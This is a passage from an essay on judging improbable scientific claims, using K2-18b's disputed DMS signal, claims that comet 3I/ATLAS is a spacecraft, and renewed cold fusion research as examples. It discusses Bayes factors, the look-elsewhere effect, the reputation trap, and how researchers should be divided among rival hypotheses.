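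The core should keep well in its sealed tube, but waiting is still risky because the rover is carrying it. If the rover breaks down, a retrieval mission will have to go to wherever it stopped. China plans to launch its own sample-return mission, Tianwen-3, in 2028 and bring rocks back in 2031. Those rocks will come from a different place, so they might help with level 7 but cannot show what made the spots at Jezero.

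### A gas on K2-18b

The best-known recent claim from outside the solar system concerns K2-18b, a planet 124 light years away with about 8.6 times the mass of the Earth. Astronomers can't photograph its surface, so they study the starlight it blocks when it passes in front of its star. It blocks about 0.3% of the light, and gases in its atmosphere change that by roughly a hundredth of a percentage point at the wavelengths they absorb. They compare the pattern of these changes with what each gas would produce.

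In 2023 a team led by Nikku Madhusudhan at the University of Cambridge reported that the Webb telescope had detected methane at 5 sigma and carbon dioxide at 3 sigma in the atmosphere of K2-18b. They suggested that the planet might have an ocean beneath a hydrogen atmosphere, and saw a weak hint of dimethyl sulphide (DMS), a gas that on Earth comes mostly from life in the sea. In April 2025 Madhusudhan, Constantinou and colleagues reported data at longer wavelengths in *New Constraints on DMS and DMDS in the Atmosphere of K2-18 b*. They found that DMS or a related gas, dimethyl disulphide (DMDS), could explain the data at about 3 sigma, while most of the molecules predicted for the planet could not.

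That analysis left out the earlier data at shorter wavelengths. In May a group fitted all of Webb's data together, using several programs to process it, and concluded in *Insufficient evidence for DMS and DMDS in the atmosphere of K2-18 b* (2025) that the evidence did not support either gas. Others disputed the statistics of the 3-sigma result. Jake Taylor at Oxford found that a flat line, with no gases at all, adequately fit the new data.

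The list of molecules also mattered, because a comparison can only favour a gas that is on the list. The problem of unconceived alternatives therefore applies to identifying the gas as well as its source. The Cambridge group then searched more widely, and Pica-Ciamarra, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Search for Trace Molecules*, called for more observations to tell the candidate gases apart.

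Even a certain detection of DMS would not show that life produced it. Computer models in *A water-rich interior in the temperate sub-Neptune K2-18 b revealed by JWST* (2025) produce DMS without life, starting from hydrogen sulphide in a deep atmosphere. They also produce methanethiol, a similar gas that existing data cannot distinguish from DMS. Life could also be the source, but an earlier model summarised in *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life* (2025) implies that it would have to release about twenty times as much sulphur as life on Earth does for DMS to be detectable.

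By the spring of 2026 Webb had observed six transits of K2-18b. *Organosulfur Chemistry on sub-Neptunes* (2026) describes both the statistical evidence for DMS and DMDS and the claim that the planet could have an ocean as highly disputed. Methane is the best-established part of the original claims. On the CoLD scale, DMS on K2-18b has not securely reached level 1, whereas nobody doubts that the Martian spots exist. The debate about K2-18b has also not followed the order of the scale, since theorists found a non-biological source for DMS, a level 4 question, before anyone had established that it was there.

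### Would more planets help?

Astronomers could try to make up for weak evidence on one planet by surveying many. Kipping (2026) calculated how many they would need if they assumed nothing about how often non-living processes imitate life. A simplified version of the problem shows why the result is discouraging.

Suppose a survey finds the same gas on all N planets it examines. If none of them has life, some other process makes the gas at an unknown rate. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the probability that all N planets have the gas is 1/(N + 1). Now suppose instead that life also makes the gas, on an equally unknown fraction of planets. The Bayes factor in favour of life is

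1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1).

For 25 planets this is only about 3.9. Reaching 10, a common mark for strong evidence, takes more than 12,000 planets, which agrees with Kipping's minimum of about 10,000. Under some other assumptions, he needs about ten trillion planets. Each planet with the gas adds little because it is also evidence that the unknown process is common.

Assuming complete ignorance is pessimistic, though, and research can reduce that ignorance. If chemists could show that non-living processes make the gas on at most 1% of such planets, a single planet with the gas would give a Bayes factor of about 100 in the same simple model. Studying how non-living chemistry produces apparent signs of life may therefore be more useful than a much larger telescope survey, at least until astronomers know roughly how often this happens.

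### How the two teams announced their results

Both teams published in peer-reviewed journals and said they had not proved that life was present. NASA publicised Cheyava Falls within days of finding it in July 2024 but did not formally announce it as a potential biosignature until the *Nature* paper came out fourteen months later. The University of Cambridge presented the K2-18b result as the strongest hints yet of biological activity outside the solar system. It also published the 3-sigma figure, and the team estimated that 16 to 24 more hours of Webb time might raise it to 5 sigma.

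The Cambridge team's 3-sigma figure made its claim about K2-18b easier to check, but it also made the claim sound more secure than it was, because it measured only how well certain gases fitted the data under certain assumptions. Hurowitz and colleagues gave no comparable figure for Mars. They described what they had observed, listed the explanations that do not involve life and explained what evidence would distinguish between them.

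Sean Duffy, NASA's acting administrator, was less careful. He told reporters that scientists had said "we can't find another explanation" and that this could be the clearest sign of life yet found on Mars, according to The Washington Times (2025). But NASA's press release that day quoted Katie Stack Morgan, the mission's project scientist, as saying of non-biological explanations that "we cannot rule them out". Nicky Fox, NASA's head of science, also told reporters that "we don't know for sure that's what it is", Gizmodo reported.

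Webb's data on K2-18b are public, and other astronomers reanalysed them within weeks of the announcement. NASA has also published the rover's measurements, so outsiders can test the team's reasoning, but they cannot examine the rock more closely than the rover did.

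## The claim that comet 3I/ATLAS might be a spacecraft

The Cheyava Falls team considered microbes because microbes on Earth leave the same minerals behind. In July 2025 the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb and two colleagues suggested something more startling on much weaker grounds, that 3I/ATLAS, a comet from outside the solar system, might be an alien spacecraft. Earlier cases showed the harm in ignoring an unlikely hypothesis, but this one shows what can go wrong when people give a hypothesis special attention before they have evidence pointing to it in particular.

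The ATLAS survey, which had also found the asteroid 2024 YR4, discovered the object from Chile on 1 July 2025. It was approaching at about 58 kilometres a second, too fast for the Sun's gravity to have held it, so it must have come from another star system. Astronomers named it 3I/ATLAS because it was the third interstellar object they had found. The first, 'Oumuamua, found in 2017, had sped up slightly with no visible gas to push it, and Loeb had argued that it might be artificial. The second, Borisov, found in 2019, was plainly a comet, an icy body that sheds gas and dust as the Sun warms it.

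### Nine features

In *Is the Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Technology?*, Hibberd, Crowl and Loeb (2025) called their paper "largely a pedagogical exercise" and said they did not necessarily believe the hypothesis. They listed nine features that support it and gave probabilities for some of them. The table combines the last two, which concern how little thrust the object would need to reach Jupiter or Mars.

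| Feature | Stated chance | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Orbit tilted only 5° from the plane of Earth's orbit, but running backwards | 0.2% | 0.4% if a forward orbit would also have counted |
| Too large for an asteroid | Under a millionth of 'Oumuamua's | Assumes that it is not a comet |
| No sign of gas | None given | Telescopes soon found gas |
| Passes near Venus, Mars and Jupiter | 0.005% | Chosen after the orbit was known |
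| Behind the Sun, as seen from Earth, when closest to the Sun | 7% | Not very unusual |
| Best place to brake is the point closest to the Sun | None given | True of any such object |
| Came from a crowded part of the sky, which delayed its discovery | None given | Natural objects come from there too |
| Needs little thrust to reach Jupiter or Mars | None given | Follows from passing near them |

These nine features are not all separate pieces of evidence. The object seemed too large only because the paper assumed that its light came from a bare surface 20 kilometres across. If gas and dust surrounded it, the solid part could be much smaller and the object much less rare, as the paper acknowledged. The discovery of gas therefore removed two of the features at once.

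### The Loeb scale

In August, *The Loeb Scale* (Eldadi, Tenenbaum and Loeb, 2025) proposed rating interstellar objects from 0 to 10, on the model of the Torino scale for asteroids. Levels 0 and 1 are for natural objects and levels 2 and 3 for increasingly anomalous ones. At level 4, astronomers should formally consider whether the object is technological and observe it more intensively. Levels 5 to 7 are for suspected technology and levels 8 to 10 for confirmed technology. The paper gives Borisov a 0 and 'Oumuamua and 3I/ATLAS a 4 each, but says that a 4 "does not imply artificial origin".

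The rating is hard to justify even by the scale's own rules. An object must meet the criteria for level 3 before it can reach level 4, and those include an acceleration far beyond what escaping gas could cause and the lack of a satisfactory natural explanation "after a comprehensive analysis". In July nobody had published a measurement of any such acceleration for 3I/ATLAS, and astronomers had been studying the object for only about five weeks when the paper appeared.

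Trivedi and Loeb (2025), in *Quantitative Mapping of the Loeb Scale*, then turned the levels into a numerical score. A score makes the assessment easier to check, but somebody still has to choose which features count. It is also easy to misread, as when IBTimes UK wrongly reported that the scale measures the probability of artificial origin.

By October 2025, Loeb had separately put the chance that the object was not fully natural at 30–40%, as quoted in *The illogical logic of Avi Loeb and the 3I/ATLAS clown show* (2025), a hostile blog post. This is consistent with his repeated statement that the object was most likely natural, but it is an extremely high probability for an alien spacecraft.

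### The argument for taking it seriously

Loeb's best argument works even with a much lower figure. The chance may be small, but the consequences would be enormous and the observations cost little. He wrote of a "duty to consider a low probability event", according to IBTimes UK's *It Might Save Or Destroy Us*. IBTimes UK's *3I/ATLAS Shock* reports that he also compared the choice to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance that God exists makes it prudent to believe, and cited the attacks of 11 September 2001 and 7 October 2023 as failures to prepare for unlikely events. The object would also leave for good within months, so astronomers could not put off the decision.

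Szocik and Loeb (2026), in *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?*, give a more careful version. They treat a "candidate technosignature", a possible sign of technology, as a reason to seek better evidence, not as a conclusion about the object's origin. They argue that investigators should say which observations could distinguish the competing explanations and whether these are worth the resources. Investigators should stop giving the object special priority once natural explanations account for the data or further work is unlikely to produce useful evidence.

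This is a good description of the middle status, and the reasoning about the value of information is the same as for asteroid 2024 YR4. But the astronomers who requested Webb time for that asteroid had a probability calculated from its measured orbit. Loeb had no comparable calculation, and large stakes cannot replace one. If large stakes were enough, they would justify the same attention to every comet, since any comet might be a disguised spacecraft.

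Loeb raised the possibility that a technological object "masquerades as a natural comet". That makes the hypothesis harder to refute but weakens the case for making observations to test it. If a disguised spacecraft would look just like a comet, no observation of its gas or dust could tell the two apart.

### Choosing the anomalies afterwards

The most impressive figure in the July paper is the 0.005% chance of passing so near Venus, Mars and Jupiter. Hibberd and colleagues assumed that the object could have arrived at any time, and calculated the chance that each planet would be at least as well placed as it was. If a planet and the object are X degrees apart, as seen from the Sun, at their closest approach, the chance of their being that close or closer is 2X/360. This gives 5.5% for Venus, 4.0% for Mars and 2.2% for Jupiter, and multiplying the three gives 0.005%.

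Multiplying such figures makes almost anything look improbable. Three planets in ordinary positions, at 50% each, would give 12.5%. The right comparison is how often three random percentages would have a product as small as 0.005%, which is about 0.3% of the time, or sixty times as often. The three planets were also chosen after the orbit was known. If any three of the eight planets would have counted, a coincidence this good would turn up about 4% of the time. Describing the object as passing "near" Venus was also generous, since it came no closer than about 97 million kilometres, some 250 times the distance from the Earth to the Moon.

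The same problem affects the whole list. Suppose that astronomers measure 40 independent features of a comet, and that each has a 1% chance of looking odd. The chance that at least one looks odd is

1 − 0.99^40 = 33%.

The chance of two or more odd features is about 6%, although someone who noticed two and multiplied their probabilities would report 1 in 10,000. This is the look-elsewhere effect again, but it is harder to correct for here because, while physicists can count the masses they searched, nobody can list all the features Loeb might have found remarkable.

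Loeb's list of anomalies kept growing. Titles in his *Opinion Essays by Avi Loeb* mention a 12th in mid-November 2025, 15 in December and 22 in March 2026. One later addition was that the object would pass Jupiter at almost exactly the distance where the planet's gravity gives way to the Sun's. New Space Economy's *3I/ATLAS Anomalies* (2025) gives this a probability of 0.00004. But nobody had predicted that a spacecraft would do this, and many other distances would have seemed just as meaningful. Loeb evidently knew of the objection, because he asked in a December title whether anomalies deserve attention "if they were not forecasted".

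He nevertheless told The Debrief, "If you combine all of them, the probability is extremely small". Even if that probability were calculated correctly, it would not be enough to judge whether the object is a spacecraft, because Bayes' rule also requires the probability of the same features if it were one. The July paper counted closeness to Mars as a sign of interest in Mars, and distance from Earth as a sign of caution about Earth. If both closeness and distance fit the hypothesis, neither is strong evidence for it.

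### Ordinary explanations and a sample of three

Several of the features have explanations that apply to other comets. 3I/ATLAS had a tail pointing towards the Sun, which James, in *3i anti-tail*, a post on the British Astronomical Association's forum, attributes to heavy dust grains that sunlight does not easily push away. Loeb said that nickel without iron was known only from industrial alloys. National Geographic explains that nickel vapour so far from the Sun is surprising because metals need great heat to vaporise. But astronomers using the Very Large Telescope in Chile had reported it around ordinary comets in 2021, and they later found iron around 3I/ATLAS too.

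In March 2026, Loeb described 3I/ATLAS's high proportion of deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, as an anomaly. The writer Brian Dunning points out that chemistry at very low temperatures concentrates deuterium, so a comet that formed somewhere very cold should have more of it. Comet researchers treated the same measurement as a clue to where the object formed.

Some oddities may remain unexplained, but we should expect oddities in only the third known interstellar object. If astronomers measure some quantity, such as speed, for three objects drawn from the same population, the newest has a two in three chance of having either the highest or the lowest value. 3I/ATLAS was the fastest of the three. The first two also differed sharply from each other, as *The Feasibility of a Spacecraft Flyby with the Third Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS* (2025) notes, so astronomers had little idea of what was normal.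 Closer scrutiny also turns up more differences. Universe Today's *Why Are Interstellar Comets So Weird?* compares the comet to a stranger in a small town whom everyone examines for peculiarities.

Jason Wright, an astronomer at Penn State who runs a centre for research on extraterrestrial intelligence, published replies to Loeb's list in November 2025. He wrote that "zero planetary scientists" give the claims any credence, according to Jalopnik's *Scientists Are Now Bickering About Whether 3I/ATLAS Exploded*.

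### Privileging the hypothesis

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this kind of error in 2009. *Privileging The Hypothesis*, by Yudkowsky and Nesov, defines it as singling out a hypothesis for attention without enough evidence to justify it. Yudkowsky imagined detectives with no clues to a murder in a town of a million people. One detective suggests they consider whether Mortimer Snodgrass did it. The detective does not claim that Snodgrass is guilty, but has no more reason to investigate him than to investigate anyone else.

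Most of the evidence in such a case is needed to narrow the field to a few suspects. If each clue halves the number of possible culprits, it takes about 20 clues to get from a million people to one. It takes about 17 to get down to ten suspects, and only three or four more to choose among them. A detective who starts with Snodgrass has skipped the first 17 clues. Any clue that fits him, such as brown hair, will then seem more important than it is, because nobody is checking how many other people it fits.

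Similarly, an unexplained feature of 3I/ATLAS may count against the idea that the object resembles comets from our own solar system, but it also fits many kinds of natural object that astronomers have not yet seen. The philosopher Christopher Cowie, who co-wrote the work on unconceived alternatives discussed in connection with Mars, made this point about 'Oumuamua, arguing that the failure of the available natural explanations does not make an artificial one probable.

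Suppose, for illustration, that one interstellar object in a million is a spacecraft. Reaching a credence of 40% that 3I/ATLAS is one would then require its features to be about 670,000 times as probable for a spacecraft as for a natural object. Starting from 1% would require a factor of about 66. Loeb's list does not come close to establishing even a factor of 66.

Yudkowsky's objection can go too far. The spacecraft hypothesis is not as arbitrary as a name picked from the phone book, since humans have sent probes out of the solar system. Peirce's advice also allows people to test an improbable idea early when the test takes few resources. And someone has to propose a hypothesis before anyone can look for the evidence that would single it out. The error is to give one hypothesis more attention than the evidence supports, and then to treat that attention as a sign that the hypothesis is a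 serious contender.

### Extraordinary claims

Critics of such claims often quote the astronomer Carl Sagan, who popularised the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Bayes' rule supports the maxim, which explains why a 6-sigma result did not justify believing that neutrinos travel faster than light.

Sagan's maxim is about belief, though. *Is Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Tech?* (2025), on the site Spaceweather.com, points out that Sagan never forbade people to discuss a claim before they had proof. If scientists needed extraordinary evidence before they could look, they would rarely find any. The maxim also doesn't specify which claims are extraordinary. In 1983, many gastroenterologists would have considered it extraordinary to claim that bacteria cause ulcers, but a series of fairly ordinary clinical trials changed their minds. The evidence has to be strong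 in total, but it can consist of ordinary results.

### What the telescopes were looking for

Astronomers had good reasons to observe 3I/ATLAS as a comet, without the spacecraft hypothesis. It carried material from another star system and would never return. Hubble, Webb, the VLT and spacecraft around Mars all observed it. ESO's *Older than the Sun* reports that the VLT made the first measurements of certain chemical fingerprints in an interstellar comet. The measurements suggest that 3I/ATLAS formed in the outskirts of an old star system and may be much older than the Sun.

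Radio searches for artificial signals depended on the idea that the comet might be a spacecraft, at least in a general form. Human-built spacecraft communicate with very narrowband signals, which natural sources do not produce, so astronomers looked for these. The Allen Telescope Array in California and MeerKAT in South Africa found none. *Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope* (2025) reports a search in December 2025, around the time the comet was closest to Earth, which could have detected a transmitter of about 100 milliwatts (a mobile phone can transmit at several hundred). Li, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *Narrowband Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST*, used a 500-metre dish in China on four dates and excluded transmitters above about 3 milliwatts in the band they searched.

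These limits apply only to a transmitter that was on at the time, used the frequencies searched and sent enough power towards Earth. *Periodic Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST* (2026) therefore examines the same observations for signals that repeat at intervals, though no search of this kind could detect a probe that was not transmitting.

The searches did not depend on Loeb's anomalies either. The Green Bank paper says there is no evidence that any interstellar object is artificial, and justifies the search on the grounds that few such objects are known and interstellar probes are plausible. The same programme had searched Borisov, which rates 0 on the Loeb scale. *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025) describes such searches and concludes that the data strongly support a comet. Searching every interstellar object for signals is better than waiting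 for someone to declare one strange, because it takes few resources and nobody has to decide which oddities matter.

Loeb was largely right that the observations needed few resources, but most of the ones that needed little would have happened anyway. His campaign also harmed public understanding. Wright complained, in *Loeb's 3I/ATLAS "Anomalies" Explained*, that Loeb hedged his probability while making the comet "sound weird enough" to worry people. Szocik and Loeb themselves warn that presenting a score as an "alien likelihood" risks false alarms and could damage the credibility of the search for alien technology.

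### Where the matter stands

NASA never treated the object as a likely spacecraft. Tom Statler, a planetary scientist at the agency, said it "very, very strongly resembles" known comets, according to IBTimes UK's *3I/ATLAS Trajectory*. NASA repeated at a press conference in November 2025 that the object was a comet. The US government shutdown had delayed the release of images from Mars, and Loeb and a member of Congress protested the delay.

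Hibberd and colleagues at least made a prediction that could fail. They calculated that a probe sent to intercept Earth would best arrive between 21 November and 5 December 2025, but none came. The comet passed Earth on 19 December without manoeuvring. IFLScience reported that Loeb then called it "most likely natural", but he kept it at level 4. Under Szocik and Loeb's own rule for withdrawing priority, he should have lowered the rating. The Torino rating of 2024 YR4 fell to 0 once new observations had ruled out a significant threat, but the Loeb rating of 3I/ATLAS stayed the same after the object was found to be shedding gas, as comets do.

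The comet passed Jupiter in March 2026 and is leaving the solar system for good, according to Space Daily's *Interstellar comet 3I/ATLAS arrived from the direction of Sagittarius* (2026). In June NASA was still dismissing the claim that it was a probe, and IBTimes UK's *Where is the 3I/ATLAS Now?* (2026) carried both sides. Astronomers expect the Rubin Observatory to find interstellar objects much more often, perhaps one every few months. Once they have observed a few dozen, they can work out how often natural objects have an orbit or composition like this one's, and anyone who proposes an anomaly can compare it with that population.

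## Low-probability research after a failed claim: cold fusion

Astronomers will soon have to stop observing 3I/ATLAS because it is leaving the solar system. Research on cold fusion, the claim that atomic nuclei can fuse near room temperature and give off useful heat, has no such natural end point. Most physicists rejected the claim within months of its announcement in 1989, but since 2015 Google, the European Union and the US government have each funded new research on it. How many people should work on a hypothesis this unlikely, and when should they stop?

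### The claim and its rejection

On 23 March 1989 two electrochemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had produced fusion on a tabletop. They had passed a current through heavy water, in which deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen, driving deuterium into a palladium electrode. The cell gave off more heat than they thought chemistry could explain.

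Deuterium nuclei repel each other, so at room temperature they almost never get close enough to fuse. Physicists also knew that about half of all deuterium fusions release a neutron, so a cell producing one watt this way would emit nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to give someone a metre away a lethal dose within an hour. Fleischmann and Pons were unharmed, so their claim required a new kind of nuclear reaction as well as a way around the repulsion.

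Most laboratories that tried the experiment found nothing. At a physics meeting in Baltimore on 1 May, Nathan Lewis of Caltech argued that hot spots in the cell could distort the heat measurements, that the palladium might be releasing stored chemical energy, and that the pair had run too few controls. In November a panel advising the US Department of Energy found no convincing evidence of a useful energy source. It opposed special funding but was sympathetic to modest support for focused experiments.

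In 2004 the department asked eighteen reviewers to look again. About a third were at least somewhat convinced that nuclear reactions had occurred, and nearly all thought agencies should consider well-designed individual proposals. Both reviews thus gave the subject something like the middle status. But *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026) reports that some researchers complained that the funding never came. Messinger, Metzler and Price are supporters of the field, and two of them work on a government-funded cold fusion project.

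Messinger and colleagues also argue that the early failures proved less than people assumed, because Fleischmann and Pons had published too little detail for others to repeat their experiment. The pair reportedly saw extra heat in only 10–20% of their electrodes, and a well-known failed attempt at MIT tested just one. If those figures are right, a single test would miss a real effect 80–90% of the time, and a laboratory would need 14 to 29 electrodes for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This is a fair criticism of the MIT test, but it does not address the objection about neutrons or explain why there is still no reliable recipe after 37 years.

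### A second look

The later programmes together cost roughly $30 million, about a thousandth of the $25 billion that governments had committed to ITER, a conventional fusion reactor in France.

| Programme | Budget | What it set out to do |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2015–2019 | About $10 million | Recreate the claimed effects under careful controls |
| HERMES (EU), 2020–2024 | Almost €4 million | Study palladium loaded with deuterium, using modern tools |
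| CleanHME (EU), 2020–2024 | €5.7 million | Develop a theory and a compact test reactor |
| ARPA-E (US), from 2023 | Just under $10 million | Find one repeatable experiment, or rule the effect out |

Google kept its cold fusion programme confidential until 2019. About 30 researchers took part, led by the chemist Curtis Berlinguette at the University of British Columbia. They reported in *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019) that they had found no evidence of the effect. The figure for the programme's budget comes from Pocketmags' *Google funds cold fusion research results still negative*.

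The test was incomplete, though. Some earlier experimenters had reported heat only when the palladium held at least 85 deuterium atoms for every 100 palladium atoms. Berlinguette told Discover, in *What Is Cold Fusion?*, that it is hard to keep palladium this heavily loaded steady long enough for reliable measurements. His team wrote that scepticism was still justified, but that nobody had yet credibly created the conditions in which the effect is supposed to occur.

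ARPA-E, the US energy department's agency for high-risk research, chose eight projects. It favoured searches for neutrons and other nuclear products over heat measurements, because small errors can look like extra heat, whereas chemical reactions cannot produce neutrons. ARPA-E's *Low Energy Nuclear Reactions Project Descriptions* (2025) describes the designs. A team at MIT received $2 million to fire lasers at metals loaded with hydrogen and look for neutrons. A University of Michigan team received $1.1 million to check claims of extra heat, using radiation detectors and a calorimeter sensitive to microwatts. Two other teams, at Michigan and Texas Tech, take measurements for the rest, so that the results are not judged only by people hoping for them.

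Berlinguette's group then asked whether chemistry can speed up fusion that is already happening. In August 2025 they reported in *Nature* that they had fired deuterium ions at a palladium target while an electrochemical cell pushed more deuterium in from the other side. According to UBC, one volt loaded as much deuterium as would normally take 800 atmospheres of pressure, and fusion rates rose by 15% on average. The device produced about a billionth of a watt from 15 watts of input, according to Nature Asia. The ions were as energetic as nuclei at over 100 million degrees, so this was not cold fusion, and the team did not claim it was.

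*Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime* (Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues, 2025) reported a stranger result from an ARPA-E-funded experiment with much slower ions. The fusion rate should fall very steeply as ions slow down, but below 2.5 keV the rate in palladium and titanium stopped falling. At the lowest energy, it was more than 10¹⁸ times what theory predicts for bare nuclei. The multiple is so large because the predicted rate is almost zero. By the standard formula, the chance of fusion in a collision drops by a factor of more than 10²⁰ between the fastest and slowest ions in the experiment, so even after the boost, fusion was far rarer with the slow ones.

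*Nature Communications* published the work in July 2026. Researchers are not sure of the cause, according to Berkeley Lab's *When it comes to fusion materials matter* (2026). Electrons in the metal partly hide the nuclei's charges from each other, which makes fusion easier, but *Nuclear fusion in muonic molecules and in deuterated metals* (2008) had already judged this effect too weak to explain the cold fusion claims. A second group found a similar plateau and, in *Thermal deuteron-deuteron fusion in metallic targets* (2026), attributed it to deuterium nuclei fusing at the ordinary speeds they have inside the metal. That would be closer to what Fleischmann and Pons had in mind, though at rates that only a particle detector can reveal.

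Karahadian and colleagues ran a control that is the most telling observation about the original claim. When they loaded the foils electrochemically, as Fleischmann and Pons had, but with the ion beam off, the proton signal fell to background. This gives no support to fusion by electrolysis alone, but it does not exclude fusion deeper inside the foil, because the detector could register protons only from near the surface.

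### The reputation trap

In 2011 the philosopher Huw Price bet a physicist friend a dinner over which of two claims was less improbable. OPERA had reported neutrinos travelling faster than light, and Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer, said he had a cold fusion reactor producing commercial amounts of heat. The friend chose the neutrinos because respectable scientists had measured them. Price chose Rossi because faster-than-light neutrinos would overturn relativity, whereas Rossi's reactor needed only an unknown way of releasing energy that nuclei certainly contain.

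The friend was judging by reputation, which is usually sensible. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, reprints his 2015 essay about what happens when scientists judge by reputation alone. He describes a reputation trap, in which anyone who looks at a disgraced subject with an open mind risks disgrace too. Respectable scientists therefore stay away, and those already in the trap cannot argue their way out because nobody reads their evidence. An idea that might justify a little work despite its low probability then gets no attention. Price thinks this is dangerous when wrongly dismissing an idea would be a great loss, as it would be for a cheap, clean source of energy.

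There is some evidence for the trap. The Caltech physicist David Goodstein described cold fusion in 1994 as a pariah field whose papers almost never appeared in refereed journals. Its researchers felt under siege and avoided criticising one another, so the isolation made their work worse. The Nobel laureate physicist Julian Schwinger adopted the nuclear interpretation "as a working hypothesis" to look for a mechanism and propose tests. *Physical Review Letters* rejected his paper with what he called contempt, and he resigned from the American Physical Society.

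Cold fusion research was never completely isolated. Ventura's *Cold Fusion & LENR* (2026), published on a website sympathetic to the subject, recounts experiments by Navy laboratories and NASA scientists. The isolation has also eased, partly because Google lent its name to the research. Quanta Magazine's *Is There Anything Left in the Dream of Cold Fusion?* (2026) reports that Price still thinks scientists are too dismissive, and that a journal had recently rejected his paper on the subject.

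### Replies to Price

One reply is that scientists have a strong incentive to work on cold fusion, since whoever confirmed it would win a Nobel Prize. *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), a post on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True, makes this argument and calls the incentive an "anti-reputation trap". But a researcher is more likely to damage her career than to win the prize. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a young physicist thinks there is a 1% chance that the effect is real and, if it is, a 5% chance that she will be the one to prove it. Her chance of the prize is 1 in 2,000. If working on cold fusion also has a 20% chance of ending her career, the prize would have to be worth 400 times as much to her as her career to justify the risk.

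The argument from limited funds is stronger. Funders have to compare cold fusion with other applications, which may well offer a better chance of a smaller gain. A large possible payoff is not enough to justify the spending. If working cold fusion were worth a trillion dollars, a $10 million programme would break even on average with only a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to it. But the same calculation, like Loeb's appeal to large stakes, would justify almost any proposal for cheap energy that nobody can strictly rule out.

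Messinger and colleagues think that, with so much at stake, the 1989 panel should have asked whether there was convincing evidence against an effect rather than for one. That standard is too weak, because it would keep every unrefuted claim that promises large benefits under consideration. The panel's sympathy for modest, focused experiments was arguably a better response to the stakes.

Past failures also count. Price chose Rossi as his leading example, and in 2016 Rossi's American backer said it had been unable to substantiate his results. Rossi and the backer went to court and settled the next year, and no reactor has reached the market.

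Finally, attention can encourage bad work. When the Japanese boiler maker Miura announced a partnership in 2021 with Clean Planet, a company developing cold fusion heaters, it mentioned Google's interest in the field, although Google's researchers had found no effect. But Messinger and colleagues reasonably argue that leaving the subject to private investors is worse, since companies keep their results secret. Funding the research publicly and requiring publication seems the better way to limit this harm.

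### Dividing the researchers

The philosopher Philip Kitcher asked in 1990 how a scientific community should divide its members among rival hypotheses. When many scientists already work on the most probable hypothesis, the last to join them add very little, so some may contribute more by working on a less probable one.

Suppose that exactly one of two hypotheses is true, that their probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, and that 100 researchers are available. If n people work on a hypothesis that has probability q, their chance of establishing it is

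q × (1 − e^(−0.05n)).

If the hypothesis is true, 10 people have a 39% chance of showing it, 20 people 63% and 60 people 95%. At the best split, moving one more person either way gains nothing, so

0.95 × e^(−0.05a) = 0.05 × e^(−0.05b),

where a and b are the numbers on the likely and unlikely hypotheses. This gives a − b = 20 × ln 19, or about 59. Since a + b = 100, about 79 people should work on the likely hypothesis and 21 on the other. The community then has a 96.4% chance of finding the truth, compared with 94.4% if everyone works on the favourite.

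With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the best split is about 96 to 4. At 0.999 and 0.001, nobody should work on the unlikely hypothesis, because its probability is below the cut-off of about 1 in 149. But these answers depend heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Probability of the unlikely hypothesis | Assumption changed | Researchers who should work on it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | None | 21 |
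| 0.05 | Progress is slower (0.02 in place of 0.05) | 0 |
| 0.01 | None | 4 |
| 0.001 | None | 0 |
| 0.001 | Proving it is worth ten times as much | 4 |
| 0.001 | 200 researchers are available | 31 |

The fifth row illustrates Price's argument that a large enough payoff can make a very improbable hypothesis worth pursuing. The last row shows a weakness of the model. It assigns 31 people to a 1 in 1,000 chance because it includes no other questions for them to work on, whereas real physicists have many. The model also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, that researchers are interchangeable, and that work on one hypothesis reveals nothing about the other. The last assumption fits cold fusion badly, because an experimenter who finds the error behind the extra heat also learns that the heat was not nuclear.

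Kitcher thought that ambition could help persuade researchers to be among the 21, because someone who wants credit has a reason to avoid a crowded field. Michael Strevens argued in 2003 that giving all the credit to whoever succeeds first leads researchers to divide themselves among projects in roughly the way that benefits society, at least when a second discovery of the same thing adds little.

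In this example, ambition alone would not keep 21 people working on the unlikely hypothesis. If the members of each group are equally likely to get the credit, a researcher on the likely hypothesis has a 1.2% chance of getting it, and one on the unlikely hypothesis has a 0.15% chance. The surprising discovery would have to bring about 7.6 times as much credit to keep them there. A Nobel Prize might do that, but a reputation trap cancels the incentive. Funders can restore it by openly paying a few people to test the unlikely hypothesis and judging them by how well they do the tests, which is roughly what ARPA-E did.

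### When to stop

The criteria for starting work on a hypothesis do not determine when to give it up, and a provisional status with no firm end can last for years, as Makena's did. Nobody can prove that cold fusion never happens. Labinger and Weininger discuss cold fusion in *Controversy in Chemistry* under the question "How Do You Prove a Negative?" To stop funding the work, a funder needs only to judge that more tests are no longer worth their cost.

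A failed test should count more heavily against an effect the more likely it was to detect that effect if real. If credence starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and each test would detect a real effect half the time, every failure halves the odds. After three failures the odds are 1 to 152, just past the point at which the model above assigns nobody to the hypothesis. If each test would detect the effect only 10% of the time, reaching that point takes 20 failures. Failures with a shared cause count for less, so if ten laboratories all loaded too little deuterium, their results amount to little more than one test.

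Supporters can abuse this reasoning. The physicist Norman Ramsey, who co-chaired the 1989 panel, threatened to resign unless its report included a preamble saying that not all the claims could yet be "either proved or disproved". The preamble also noted that if supporters cannot say when the effect will appear, any failed experiment "can be discounted as merely not working for unknown reasons". Supporters should therefore have to specify in advance the metal, the loading and the result that would count against their claim. If they cannot do so after many years, that is a reason to stop giving the hypothesis priority.

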